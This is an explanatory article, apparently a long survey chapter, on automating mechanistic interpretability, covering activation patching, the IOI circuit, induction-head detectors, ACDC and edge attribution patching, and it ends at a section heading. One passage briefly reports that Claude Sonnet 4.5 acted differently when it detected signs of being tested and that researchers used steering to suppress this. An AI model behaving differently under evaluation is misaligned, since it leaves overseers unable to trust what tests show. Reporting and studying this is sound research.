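# Automating mechanistic interpretability: from simple metrics to AI systems that reverse-engineer neural networks

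## What does a researcher do when reverse-engineering a neural network by hand?

Mechanistic interpretability is the field of AI research that tries to work out how a neural network computes its outputs. Researchers study the network's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and the internal activity those weights produce on a given input. Developers design the training process, but they do not choose the procedure the network learns, which can be strange. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a review by 29 researchers, gives the example of a small network trained on modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces. The network used Fourier transforms, which researchers recognised only in retrospect. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares reverse-engineering a network to turning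 compiled software back into readable source code.

Researchers have done much of the work of reverse-engineering neural networks by hand, on one small piece of one network at a time. The network being studied is called the target model. Automating this work means taking over some of what researchers do, so the manual process comes first.

### The parts of a transformer

Today's language models are mostly transformers, a type of network that handles text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that may be hundreds long in a small model and tens of thousands long in a large one. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, each of which adds something to it. Elhage and colleagues call the running total the residual stream and treat it as a communication channel: it does no processing itself, but every layer reads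 from it and writes its result back by addition. If we leave out a rescaling step, the stream after layer $\ell$ is

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

where $h'_\ell$ is the stream once the attention part of the layer has made its addition.

The attention part consists of several attention heads working in parallel. Each head moves information from one token's position to another's. It computes a "query" vector at the receiving position and a "key" vector at each position that might supply information. The match between query and key determines how much weight each supplying position gets. A third vector, the "value", holds the information the head copies. Researchers say that a head "attends" to the tokens with high weight, and the term refers only to these weights. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) part works on each position separately.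 It transforms the information already there and often adds stored facts.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the final vector by a fixed matrix, which gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score called a logit. The higher a token's logit, the more probable it is as the next token. Only the differences between logits affect these probabilities, and a difference of 1 makes one token about 2.7 times as probable as another. Because every component adds its output to the stream, a researcher can split the final vector into the contributions of each head and each MLP layer.

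### Neurons, features and circuits

Studying such a network one neuron at a time works badly. A neuron is a single unit inside an MLP layer, and many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond strongly to several things with no evident connection between them. Attention heads have the same problem. The usual explanation is the superposition hypothesis, the idea that a network can represent more concepts than its vectors have dimensions, as long as each concept comes up rarely.

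Researchers therefore look for features, which are directions in the model's internal activity that represent a recognisable concept. According to a recent survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a feature's activity must predict the presence of the concept, and changing that activity must change the model's behaviour accordingly.

The most popular tool for finding features is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small two-layer network that learns to rewrite the target model's activity $x$ as a sum

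$$x \approx \sum_i f_i\, d_i$$

in which the $d_i$ are directions from a large dictionary and nearly all of the amounts $f_i$ are zero for any one token. The dictionary comes without labels. Somebody still has to look at the texts on which a direction is active and work out what it stands for, and a dictionary can have millions of entries. It is also incomplete. Sharkey and colleagues report what happened when researchers replaced some of GPT-4's own activity with the reconstruction from a 16-million-entry SAE: the model predicted text only as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power. So an analysis built on SAE features starts with part of the computation missing.

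A circuit is a set of components or features, with the connections between them, that carries out one behaviour. Its nodes may be whole attention heads, as in the example below, or SAE features.

### Changing the activity to see what happens

Watching a component only shows what its activity correlates with. To find out what the component does, researchers interfere with it.

One way is steering, which means adding a vector to the model's internal activity while it writes. Barez and colleagues describe a case in which Anthropic researchers found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved differently when there were signs of a test. The researchers used a steering vector to suppress the model's awareness of being tested and see how it behaved without it. They did not need a full account of the mechanism to do this.

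Activation patching is more targeted. *PatchLens* (2026), a guide for non-experts, explains it with an example. In the first two runs, the model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". In the third, it gets the Colosseum prompt again, but the researcher replaces the activity at one layer and position with the activity from the same place in the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer shifts towards "Paris", the activity at that layer and position carries information that distinguishes the two prompts. The researcher repeats the third run for every layer and position of interest.

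The procedure is mechanical, but setting it up takes judgement. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, stress that an experiment can only find components that deal with the difference between the two prompts. Replacing the Colosseum with the Louvre reveals the parts that handle landmarks, while replacing the English sentence with an Italian one reveals the parts that handle language and may miss the machinery for recalling facts. The direction of the patch also matters. Copying activity from a working prompt into a corrupted one tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the behaviour, and copying the other way tests whether it is necessary. If component C responds only when both A and B do, restoring A alone achieves nothing and A looks irrelevant, although breaking A alone would have exposed it. If either A or B is enough, breaking one of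 them does no visible harm, but restoring one would expose it.

### One circuit, found by hand

The best-known manual analysis of a language model is *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022). It studies GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 attention heads, and a behaviour the researchers named indirect object identification (IOI). For example, the model should continue "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The researchers generated such sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. They measured performance as the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong name. This difference averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences, and the model gave the right name a higher logit 99.3% of the time.

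A simple procedure solves the task by finding the names, dropping any that appears twice, and outputting the one that remains. The question was whether GPT-2 small does anything like this.

They worked backwards from the output, looking first for the heads that affect the logits directly. For this they devised path patching, a variant of activation patching in which the change travels only along direct routes from one head to a chosen destination. The replacement activity came from sentences with three unrelated names, which keep the grammar but remove the answer. Patching head 9.6 (layer 9, head 6, counting from zero), 9.9 or 10.0 made the logit difference drop sharply. These heads, which they called "name movers", attended mostly to "Mary", which suggested that they copy whatever name they attend to. To check, the researchers computed what the heads would output if they attended fully to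 a given name. That name was among the five top-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

Wang and colleagues next looked for the heads that influence the queries of the name movers, then for the heads that feed those, and so on back through earlier layers. They ended up with 26 heads in seven classes.

| Class | Heads | Role in the example sentence |
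|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2 | Record, at the token after the first "John", that "John" came before it |
| Duplicate token | 3 | Signal, at the second "John", that the name has occurred before, and where |
| Induction | 4 | Do the same by another route, using the previous token heads |
| S-inhibition (S for subject) | 4 | Turn the name movers' attention away from "John" |
| Name mover | 3 | Attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
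| Negative name mover | 2 | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Take over the copying if the name movers fail |

The S-inhibition heads might pass the name movers the name to avoid ("John") or the position where that name first appeared. In ordinary sentences the two go together, so the researchers wrote sentences that changed the position but kept the name. Swapping the first two names gives "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is still "Mary" and the repeated name is still "John", but the first "John" is now where "Mary" was. The researchers ran the model on swapped sentences, saved the outputs of the four S-inhibition heads, and inserted them into runs on the original sentences.

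Without the patch, the average logit difference was 3.55, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 for "Mary". With it, the difference was −0.99, or odds of nearly 3 to 1 for "John". When the researchers instead patched from sentences with new names in the old positions, the difference fell only to 2.45. The formula $2.31\,p + 0.99\,t$ fits the results fairly well across all six combinations they tried, where $p$ is 1 if the position information is intact and −1 if it is reversed, and $t$ is 1, 0 or −1 for a name that is intact, random or reversed. The heads pass on both position and name information, but mainly position, which one would not expect from the simple procedure of finding and dropping names.

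When the researchers knocked out all three name movers at once, the logit difference surprisingly fell by only 5%, because other heads took over. This is how they discovered the backup name movers. It is unclear why the model has them, but Wang and colleagues suspect dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network and so encourages redundancy.

### Was the evidence good enough?

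To judge the whole circuit, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every head outside it with that head's average over the three-name sentences. The circuit's logit difference came within 0.46 of the full model's, which is 87% of the model's performance. This measure, called faithfulness, is a weak test, because a cruder circuit without the backup and negative heads came even closer, within 0.1, despite leaving out heads that the model can use.

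They therefore added a test of completeness. If the circuit $C$ contains everything in the model $M$ that matters, then removing the same heads $K$ from both should damage both equally, so that

$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

stays small, $F$ being the average logit difference. For random choices of $K$, and for whole classes of heads, it did. But a search for the worst case turned up sets of heads for which the gap was 3.09, almost as large as the effect they had set out to explain. The authors reported this openly, and also that they had not worked out what the MLP layers contribute. On the other hand the circuit made a prediction that came true. If the model relies on spotting the repeated name, then an extra sentence that repeats "Mary" should confuse it, and the share of wrong answers rose from 0.7% to 23.4%. An extra sentence about "John" had no such effect.

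Later work found that the hand-made circuit from 2022 explains GPT-2 small's successes much better than its failures. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) examined the rare sentences that the model gets wrong. The circuit gives the same answer as the model on over 99% of the sentences the model gets right, but on only 15.2% of those it gets wrong. On a separate set of test sentences, putting omitted heads back raised agreement on the model's errors from 14.2% to 75.1%, with almost no loss of agreement on the sentences it gets right. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) found that there isn't a single IOI circuit. In GPT-2 the mechanism depends heavily on the order in which the names appear, and the original study had averaged over both orders.

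Despite these gaps, several of which it acknowledges, the 2022 paper is one of the most careful analyses in the field. But specialists studied one narrow behaviour of a small model this closely and still left much unexplained, so manual analysis is itself an unreliable standard for judging automated methods.

### Calculation and judgement

The IOI study breaks down into six steps. Sharkey and colleagues describe much the same pipeline for circuit research generally.

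1. Choose a behaviour. This is judgement. Wang and colleagues picked IOI because it is linguistically meaningful and a simple procedure solves it. Sharkey and colleagues call the habit "streetlight interpretability": researchers study tasks that are easy to define, and attempts on arbitrary tasks have gone less well.
2. Localise the components. This is mostly calculation, a patching sweep over 144 heads. A person still has to choose the comparison sentences, the measure and the cut-off. The authors call their choice of eight backup heads, by a 2% threshold, arbitrary.
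3. Describe what each component does. Judgement again. Someone looked at attention patterns, had an idea, and gave the heads a name.
4. Test the description. Running the test is calculation. Inventing it is not: the swapped-name sentences came from a person who saw that two explanations normally coincide and thought of a way to separate them.
5. Decide whether the evidence suffices. The scores are calculation, but no formula says whether 87% is enough, or how much a worst-case gap of 3.09 should count against it.
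6. Choose what to study next. Judgement, and in the IOI study it meant leaving the MLP layers for later.

Steps 3 and 4 form a loop, which Sharkey and colleagues find the least formulaic part of the work. Researchers rely on intuition to come up with hypotheses, and they repeat the loop several times before they are satisfied. Papers usually present only the final description. This is a problem for automation, because the loop is the hardest part to write down as a procedure and there are few written examples of it to learn from.

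### Levels of automation

Automation can take over these steps a few at a time. At the lowest level, a program computes a score for one pattern that researchers already understand, such as how strongly a head behaves like an induction head on repeated random tokens. At the second level, an algorithm searches the network for the components behind a behaviour that a person has specified. At the third, a language model writes the descriptions. At the fourth, an interpretability agent, which is a language model with tools, chooses and runs its own experiments over many steps. At the fifth, the agent also decides what is worth investigating.

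| Level | Choose behaviour | Localise | Describe | Test | Judge the evidence | Choose what is next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Score for a known pattern | Person | Program, for that pattern only | Person, in advance | Person | Person | Person |
| 2. Search algorithm | Person | Program | Person | Person | Person | Person |
| 3. Model that writes descriptions | Person | Person or program | Model | Model or program | Person | Person |
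| 4. Agent that runs experiments | Person | Agent | Agent | Agent | Agent, then person | Person |
| 5. Agent that sets the questions | Agent | Agent | Agent | Agent | Agent, with people auditing | Agent |

The boundaries are rough, and one project can be at different levels for different steps. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) discusses a similar scale for AI research as a whole, from AL0 to AL5, which measures how far AI agents have moved from operational decisions towards choosing research directions. It argues that companies should report the level for each kind of task, because an overall share can hide lines of research in which AI leads every step. The same applies to interpretability, where "mostly automated" could mean that a program does the patching sweeps or that nobody checks the conclusions.

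In their January 2025 review, Sharkey and colleagues cited automation at levels 2 and 3. Language models were describing neurons and SAE features, and scoring the descriptions by how well they predicted activity on other text. An algorithm called ACDC and its faster successors could find the part of a network involved in a given task, but could not determine what the pieces do. By November 2026, Barez and colleagues could list systems that both find and explain circuits. They still want people to set the scope, audit a sample, investigate failures and decide what the findings mean, while the machine extracts and ranks candidates, drafts explanations and runs routine checks.

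Sharkey and colleagues also argued that even fully automating the pipelines of the time would not have produced satisfactory explanations, because the methods themselves were flawed. People define the tasks, and a circuit that fits the average over a task can fit individual sentences badly. Attention heads and SAE features are both imperfect units for dividing up a network, and the usual measures of faithfulness change with the details of the intervention. More capable agents don't automatically solve these problems. A program that runs the IOI procedure on a thousand behaviours would have all of these faults, and would produce far more circuits than anyone could re-examine as Zhang and colleagues re-examined one.

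## Can a simple score replace a researcher's eye?

The least ambitious way to automate interpretability is to turn one visual pattern that researchers look for into a number. The standard example is the score for induction heads, which produce an unusually clear pattern in a plot of attention weights.

### What an induction head does

An induction head continues a pattern that has already occurred in the text. According to *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022), when the current token is A, the head finds an earlier A, attends to the token B that came after it, and raises B's logit. Given "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", it favours "sat". The rule works for almost any A and B, so the head is not relying on a memorised table of common word pairs.

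This takes two heads in different layers. At first nothing at B's position shows that A came before it, so a previous-token head in an earlier layer copies A's identity there. The induction head's query, formed from the current A, can then match B's key. A one-layer model cannot do this. Barez and colleagues point out that the mechanism becomes more complicated in models with many layers and MLPs.

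Researchers first recognised these heads by eye, after plotting the attention weights as a grid with one row for each token that receives information and one column for each token that might supply it. On repeated text, an induction head produces a diagonal stripe. *Causal scrubbing results on induction heads*, a post on the Alignment Forum, selected its heads by looking at such patterns. The heads attended to the token after the previous occurrence of the current one, or often to the first token if there was none.

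### The prefix-matching score

To measure the stripe, take $L$ random tokens and feed them to the model twice in a row. A token at position $i$ in the second copy also appeared at position $i-L$, so the token that followed it is at $i-L+1$. An ideal induction head puts all its attention there. The prefix-matching score is the average weight on that position:

$$S = \frac{1}{L-1}\sum_{i=L+1}^{2L-1} A_{i,\;i-L+1}$$

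where $A_{i,j}$ is the attention from position $i$ to position $j$. The sum leaves out the last token, whose target would fall in the second copy. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) uses this version with $L=50$.

Suppose $L=4$ and the text is "lamp seven green river lamp seven green river". An invented head might give these weights:

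| Position $i$ | Token | Earlier occurrence | Target | Weight on target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | lamp | 1 | 2 (seven) | 0.9 |
| 6 | seven | 2 | 3 (green) | 0.8 |
| 7 | green | 3 | 4 (river) | 0.7 |

Its score is the average, 0.8. A head that spread its attention evenly over every position so far would score about 0.17, which is uncomfortably high for a head that does nothing. With $L=50$, the same head would score only 0.014. Very short sequences are worse still. If $L$ were 2, the target $i-L+1$ would be $i-1$, and every previous-token head would pass as a perfect induction head.

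Using random tokens rules out the possibility that a head attends to a word simply because that word could plausibly come next, as it might in ordinary text. Olsson and colleagues used sequences of 25 random tokens repeated four times, and averaged the score over ten such sequences.

### Copying scores and other detectors

The prefix-matching score measures only where a head attends. An induction head must also raise the logit of the token it attends to, so Olsson and colleagues added a copying score. They converted the head's output into its effect on every logit, subtracted the mean, kept only the positive values, and calculated the attended token's share of their total. They then rescaled that share to run from −1 to 1.

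Another version needs only the weights. It takes the matrix that maps each token a head might read to the logits the head would then change, and computes

$$\frac{\sum_k \lambda_k}{\sum_k |\lambda_k|}$$

from the matrix's eigenvalues $\lambda_k$. A positive eigenvalue means that some combination of tokens raises its own logits. Eigenvalues of 3, 2 and −1 would give 4/6, or 0.67, while an ideal copying head scores 1, as *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (2024) notes. Olsson and colleagues found that the two versions agree well in small models without MLP layers.

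Researchers disagree about whether both tests are necessary. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) uses only prefix matching, on the grounds that a high score already singles out induction heads, while less relevant heads also tend to copy. But when *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) searched for training examples that promote induction heads, a probe based only on attention did worse than one that included what the head writes. The choice of tests probably has a large effect on how many heads are identified. In Llama-3-8B, about 3% of heads have a prefix-matching score of 0.3 or more, and some reach 0.98. In the closely related Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) required a high score on both tests and found seven heads out of 1,024. The models and test details also differ,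 so the copying test may not explain the whole gap.

Detectors for other patterns need only a different target. Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, runs six of them on every head, including these:

| Detector | Where the head should attend from position $i$ |
|---|---|
| Previous-token | $i-1$ |
| Duplicate-token | An earlier copy of the same token ($i-L$ in the repeated sequence) |
| Induction | The token after that copy ($i-L+1$) |
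| First-token | The start of the text |
| Self | $i$ |

However, an attention pattern does not establish what a head does. Wang and colleagues interpreted the duplicate-token pattern in the IOI circuit as a signal that a name had occurred before. *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (2025) calls the same pattern "anti-induction" and measures it for heads that retrieve information about the token to the left.

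### Reading connections from the weights

To measure whether one head feeds another, Elhage and colleagues introduced the composition score in 2021. Let $W_1$ be the matrix that determines what the earlier head writes into the residual stream, and $W_2$ the matrix through which the later head reads from it. The score is

$$\mathrm{CS} = \frac{\lVert W_2 W_1 \rVert_F}{\lVert W_2 \rVert_F \,\lVert W_1 \rVert_F}$$

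where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. If the later head ignores every direction in which the earlier one writes, the score is zero. The calculation doesn't require running the model on any text.

In two-layer models without MLPs, the composition score is high for the link between previous-token heads and induction heads. It does much worse on GPT-2 small. Neel Nanda reported anecdotally that composition scores did not seem to work on the IOI circuit. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), in *Talking Heads*, then found that pairs of heads known to interact in that circuit did not reliably score higher than random heads.

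The researchers recovered the signal by splitting each head's matrix into 64 parts, each of which writes in a single direction. One part of S-inhibition head 8.6 scored five standard deviations above the average for that head's parts when paired with name mover 9.9. Starting from one part of another S-inhibition head, 7.9, the researchers could pick out much of the IOI circuit without running the model. But the approach did not work for the link from previous-token heads to induction heads. And although it showed a strong connection from head 8.3 to the name mover, it did not show what 8.3 does. The researchers had to read examples, guess that the head picks out relevant context, and write sentences to test the guess. After "I saw the book. I am reading the", head 8.3 gave "book" about 35% of its attention, compared with around 5% when the verb did not suit the noun.

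*Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira, 2026) proposes replacing the composition score with one that compares the directions two heads use and ignores how strongly each matrix stretches them. The paper tests how well each score ranks the 36 heads of GPT-2 small that carry a label from the IOI study or a related detector. On a measure that combines precision and recall, the new score reached 0.395 and the composition score 0.265. Since 36 is a quarter of the model's 144 heads, a random ranking would score about 0.25, so the composition score was barely better than chance. The new score is better but still ranks many unlabelled heads highly. Some of these may be worth studying. Head 4.7, for example, stood out as a hub and turned out to attend mostly to its own position.

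### Network Dissection

Vision researchers had built a comparable score several years earlier. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, set out to label the units of image-recognition networks without asking a person to look at each one. They assembled a dataset in which most images had labels for individual pixels, covering objects, parts, materials, textures and colours. For each unit $k$ they set a threshold that its activity exceeds at only 0.5% of locations. If $M_k(x)$ is the region of image $x$ above the threshold and $L_c(x)$ is the region labelled with concept $c$, the score is

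$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x)\cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x)\cup L_c(x)|}$$

or "intersection over union". If a unit is active on 100 pixels, lamps cover 150, and 50 pixels belong to both, the score is 50/200, or 0.25. Bau and colleagues counted a unit as a detector if it scored above 0.04, which is a low bar. They report that changing the bar changed the number of detectors but not how the networks ranked.

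They also compared the automatic labels with human ones, using units whose interpretation people had already agreed on. In the last convolutional layer of one network, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of the human ones. In the first layer the figures were 37% and 82%, because the dataset had too few labels for simple colours and textures. A unit that responds to something missing from the dataset gets a low score even if its role is clear.

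### What the scores are good for

The main benefit of a simple score is that it makes many models easy to compare. In *Induction Mosaic*, Nanda used the same code to chart the induction heads of about 40 open models, with one coloured cell per head. Nobody had to judge each model's attention plots by eye, which would have risked applying different standards to different models.

Olsson and colleagues computed their scores at many points during the training of 34 models (200 points for each small model). Induction heads formed abruptly early in training, in the same narrow window when the models became much better at using earlier context. Bau and colleagues used Network Dissection to test whether single units match concepts better than random mixtures of units do. They mixed the 256 units of one layer with a random rotation, which loses no information, and then detected 80% fewer distinct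 concepts.

The test for induction heads also works on speech. *In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models* (2026) applied it to a model that handles both speech and text. Random text tokens, random speech tokens and a mixture of the two all gave a similar distribution of high-scoring heads, although the scores varied in strength.

### Cut-offs and blind spots

Someone still has to decide how high a head must score to count. Olsson and colleagues acknowledge that the scores form a continuum. *What Survives the Reset* (2026) sets the cut-off at 0.3 for induction heads and 0.5 for previous-token heads. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes* accepts every head above 0.3, rejects every head below 0.1, and decides the rest by looking for a bend in the curve of scores. Xu instead measures how many times more attention a head gives to the target than to other positions, with a default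 cut-off of 50. The cut-off that best captured the heads that matter in Xu's tests was between 10 and 30 for one model with about a billion parameters and at least 100 for another.

Small details of the test can also change the result. Xu repeated the classification at five positions in the text, and 5 of 23 previous-token and self labels did not hold at every position. Olsson and colleagues say they forgot to put a start-of-text token in their copying test. Without that token, some heads that match prefixes on real text get abnormally low scores on the test sequences.

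The detectors' scores also conflict with some labels that people assigned by hand. Yamagiwa and colleagues found that the head with the highest duplicate-token score in GPT-2 small was not on Wang and colleagues' list of duplicate-token heads. Head 10.7, a negative name mover in the IOI circuit, also scores highly as an induction head, so a single label per head is too simple.

The most serious limit is that a detector finds only what somebody has already described. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) identifies a second kind of induction head, which copies the meaning of a whole word instead of one token at a time. The usual test uses random tokens, which contain few meaningful words, so it is poorly suited to finding these heads. The researchers had to design a new test, in which they added a multi-token word to the random sequence and measured each head's effect on the word's later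 tokens. To find kinds of components that nobody has thought of, researchers need to start from the model's behaviour instead of a known pattern.

### Do the labels hold on ordinary text?

A head could show a perfect stripe on random tokens but do something else on ordinary prose. Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, described a direct test of the labels in a comment published with Olsson and colleagues' paper. Redwood's researchers replaced the attention of heads in two-layer models with an idealised version and measured how much of the performance lost by removing the head this recovered. For a previous-token head, it recovered 99%. For an induction head, a rule that matched one token recovered about 65%, and a rule that also matched two tokens recovered another 10%. The label was right, but about a quarter of the induction head's contribution was still unexplained.

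Recent evidence from larger models is similar. According to *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026), induction in a 7-billion-parameter model reading prose depends on the length of the match, not just on the last token. The paper also reports that about a sixth of the attention outside default positions went to distant commas, articles and line breaks that matched no operation. This is a problem for any detector that treats attention to a token as evidence that the model uses it.

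*Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (Adler, Byers and Crovella, 2026) predicted each head's output from its average behaviour for each pair of token types, then measured how far the actual output departed from the prediction across a text corpus. This measure does not test for induction, but heads that earlier work had linked to in-context learning clustered near the top of the ranking. This suggests that they respond to context on ordinary text, although it does not show that they all do so by induction.

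Induction heads may matter less than researchers first thought. Olsson and colleagues proposed that they might account for most in-context learning, but described their evidence for large models as correlational. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) tested this in Pythia 6.9B by giving it tasks to learn from a few examples in the prompt. Removing the heads with high induction scores did little more harm than removing random heads. Removing "function vector" heads, whose outputs carry a compact representation of the task, did much more. One of those heads had a high induction score earlier in training, but the score fell as the head took on its later role, so a label can also become outdated during training. Even "previous-token head", one of the simplest labels, is disputed for one head of Pythia-160M.

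## Can an algorithm find the circuit?

Search algorithms start from a behaviour instead of a known pattern. They automate the most laborious step of the IOI study, the patching experiments that located the circuit's 26 heads. The best-known algorithm is ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), which Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues introduced in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023). Most later methods keep its setup but identify the important connections differently.

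### The model as a graph

ACDC treats the model as a graph whose nodes are the input, the attention heads, the MLP layers and the final logits. Because components communicate by adding to the residual stream, an edge runs from each node to every later node, and each node's input is a sum with one term per incoming edge. To patch an edge, ACDC replaces one term of that sum with its value from a different prompt, while every other node still receives the original value.

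GPT-2 small has only 158 nodes, but a head in its last layer can read from 144 earlier nodes through three separate inputs (query, key and value), so 432 edges lead into that head alone. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) gives a total of 32,491 edges for the whole model. A circuit is a small subset of these edges that still produces the behaviour when all the others carry the wrong information.

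### ACDC step by step

One of the behaviours Conmy and colleagues used is called Greater-Than. Given "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", GPT-2 small continues with a number above 17. In the corrupted version of the prompt the start year ends in "01", which removes the reason to avoid low numbers. The researcher supplies both sets of prompts and a threshold $\tau$. The algorithm then does the following:

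1. Run the model on the corrupted prompts and save the output of every node.
2. Go to the final node and pick one of its incoming edges. Run the model on the normal prompts, but with corrupted activity on that edge and on every edge removed so far.
3. Compare the next-token probabilities with those of the full model. If the gap has grown by less than $\tau$, remove the edge permanently. Otherwise put it back.
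4. After testing every edge into a node, move one node back towards the input and repeat.

The gap is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, which is zero when they are identical. If $G$ is the full model, $H$ the current subgraph and $H_{\text{new}}$ the subgraph without the edge being tested, the edge goes when

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G\,\|\,H_{\text{new}}) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G\,\|\,H) < \tau$$

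A higher threshold gives a smaller circuit.

Each decision ACDC makes depends on the ones before it, which causes problems when a model has backups. Suppose heads A and B both pass on the same name and either one is enough. ACDC removes A's edge, and because the output doesn't change, it leaves the edge out. When it then removes B's edge, the output changes sharply, so it puts the edge back. The final circuit contains only B, but it would have contained only A if ACDC had tested them in the other order. Conmy and colleagues report one experiment in which the order affected the result.

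### What ACDC found

On the Greater-Than task, ACDC kept 68 of GPT-2 small's roughly 32,000 edges. All 68 belonged to the circuit that researchers had found by hand, and they covered all five types of component in it. But the manual circuit has 262 edges in the version Conmy and colleagues used, so ACDC found about a quarter of them.

The result also came from a single threshold. Conmy and colleagues compared methods over many thresholds using the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is 1 if a method finds every edge of the reference circuit before it includes any others, and about 0.5 if it guesses. ACDC scored 0.853 on Greater-Than and 0.869 on IOI with KL divergence, but 0.461 and 0.589 with the measures the original researchers had used for those tasks. The 68-edge circuit came from a run that used one of these less reliable measures.

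A run on IOI took eight minutes on one GPU and returned nine heads, all among the 26 that Wang and colleagues had identified. The run missed the negative name movers. When ACDC used the logit difference, it did not find them at any threshold, because removing a component that hurts performance looks like an improvement. With KL divergence and a very low threshold, it did find them, along with several heads not in the manual circuit. Those extra heads could be errors by ACDC or omissions by Wang and colleagues, and the comparison does not show which.

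### Estimating every edge at once

ACDC has to run the model again for each edge it tests. *MechRL* (Khadka, 2026) reports between 3,401 and 19,940 runs per behaviour on GPT-2 small, and larger models have more edges and slower runs. Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda proposed in 2023, avoids these repeated runs by estimating the effect of each patch from a gradient. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) applied it to edges and called this edge attribution patching (EAP).

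Let $L$ be the measure of performance and $e$ the activity that an edge carries. The first two terms of a Taylor series give

$$L(e_{\text{corr}}) \approx L(e_{\text{clean}}) + (e_{\text{corr}} - e_{\text{clean}})^\top \frac{\partial L}{\partial e}\bigg|_{e_{\text{clean}}}$$

The second term is the edge's score: the change in activity multiplied by how sensitive the measure is to that activity. For an edge from node $u$ to node $v$ it becomes

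$$(z'_u - z_u)^\top\, \nabla_v L$$

where $z_u$ and $z'_u$ are $u$'s outputs on the normal and corrupted prompts, and $\nabla_v L$ is the gradient at $v$'s input. All edges into $v$ share this gradient, because the model simply adds them together. One run on each prompt therefore supplies every $z$, one backward pass supplies every gradient, and each of the 32,491 scores is then a single dot product. The researcher ranks the edges by the size of their scores and keeps the top ones.

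Syed and colleagues compared EAP with ACDC on three tasks with manual circuits. EAP matched the manual circuit better on two of them, even though its estimates of patching effects were poor. On a task about completing Python documentation, the estimates explained only 27% of the variation in the true effects ($R^2 = 0.27$) and tended to be about twice the true size. Rough scores can be enough because finding a good circuit only requires ranking the right edges near the top. Syed and colleagues recommend running EAP first to discard most of the graph, then running ACDC on what remains.

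### When the gradient is flat

The approximation fails badly when the model's response has levelled off. Suppose a toy edge carries a single number $e$, and performance rises with $e$ until it reaches 1 and then stays there, so $L(e) = \min(e, 1)$.

If the normal value is 0.9 and the corrupted value is 0.4, the gradient at 0.9 is 1. EAP estimates a change of $(0.4 - 0.9) \times 1 = -0.5$, which is exactly right. If the normal value is 2 and the corrupted value is 0, performance falls from 1 to 0. But the gradient at 2 is zero, so EAP scores the edge zero and discards it.

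Hanna and colleagues fixed this with integrated gradients, a technique that averages the gradient over several points between the corrupted and normal values. With five steps, the points are 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2. The gradient is 1 at the first two and 0 at the rest, so the average is 0.4.

| | Normal $e$ | Corrupted $e$ | True change | EAP | Integrated gradients, 5 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
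| Response still rising | 0.9 | 0.4 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Response levelled off | 2 | 0 | −1 | 0 | −0.8 |

More steps would bring the last figure closer to −1. The toy varies the edge's own activity, which one version of the method (EAP-IG-activations) also does, layer by layer. The version that Hanna and colleagues proposed, EAP-IG-inputs, is faster. It blends the two prompts' input vectors and lets everything downstream change together:

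$$(z'_u - z_u)^\top\, \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_v L\!\left(z' + \tfrac{k}{m}(z - z')\right)$$

Here $z$ and $z'$ without subscripts are the input vectors of the normal and corrupted prompts, and $m = 5$ steps were enough. The method also makes it possible to use KL divergence. On the normal prompt, the divergence between the model and itself is at its minimum of zero, so every gradient is zero and plain EAP cannot rank the edges.

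On six tasks in GPT-2 small, EAP-IG's circuits preserved the behaviour at least as well as EAP's. The difference was largest where EAP missed something essential. For subject–verb agreement ("The keys on the cabinet… are"), EAP undervalued the edge from the input to the first MLP layer, so many of the heads it selected had no incoming edges. When Hanna and colleagues removed those heads, the 100-edge and 200-edge circuits were empty. But on IOI, with the logit difference, both methods levelled off at about 60% of the model's performance, while circuits chosen using scores from real patching quickly exceeded 80%.

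### How good is a circuit?

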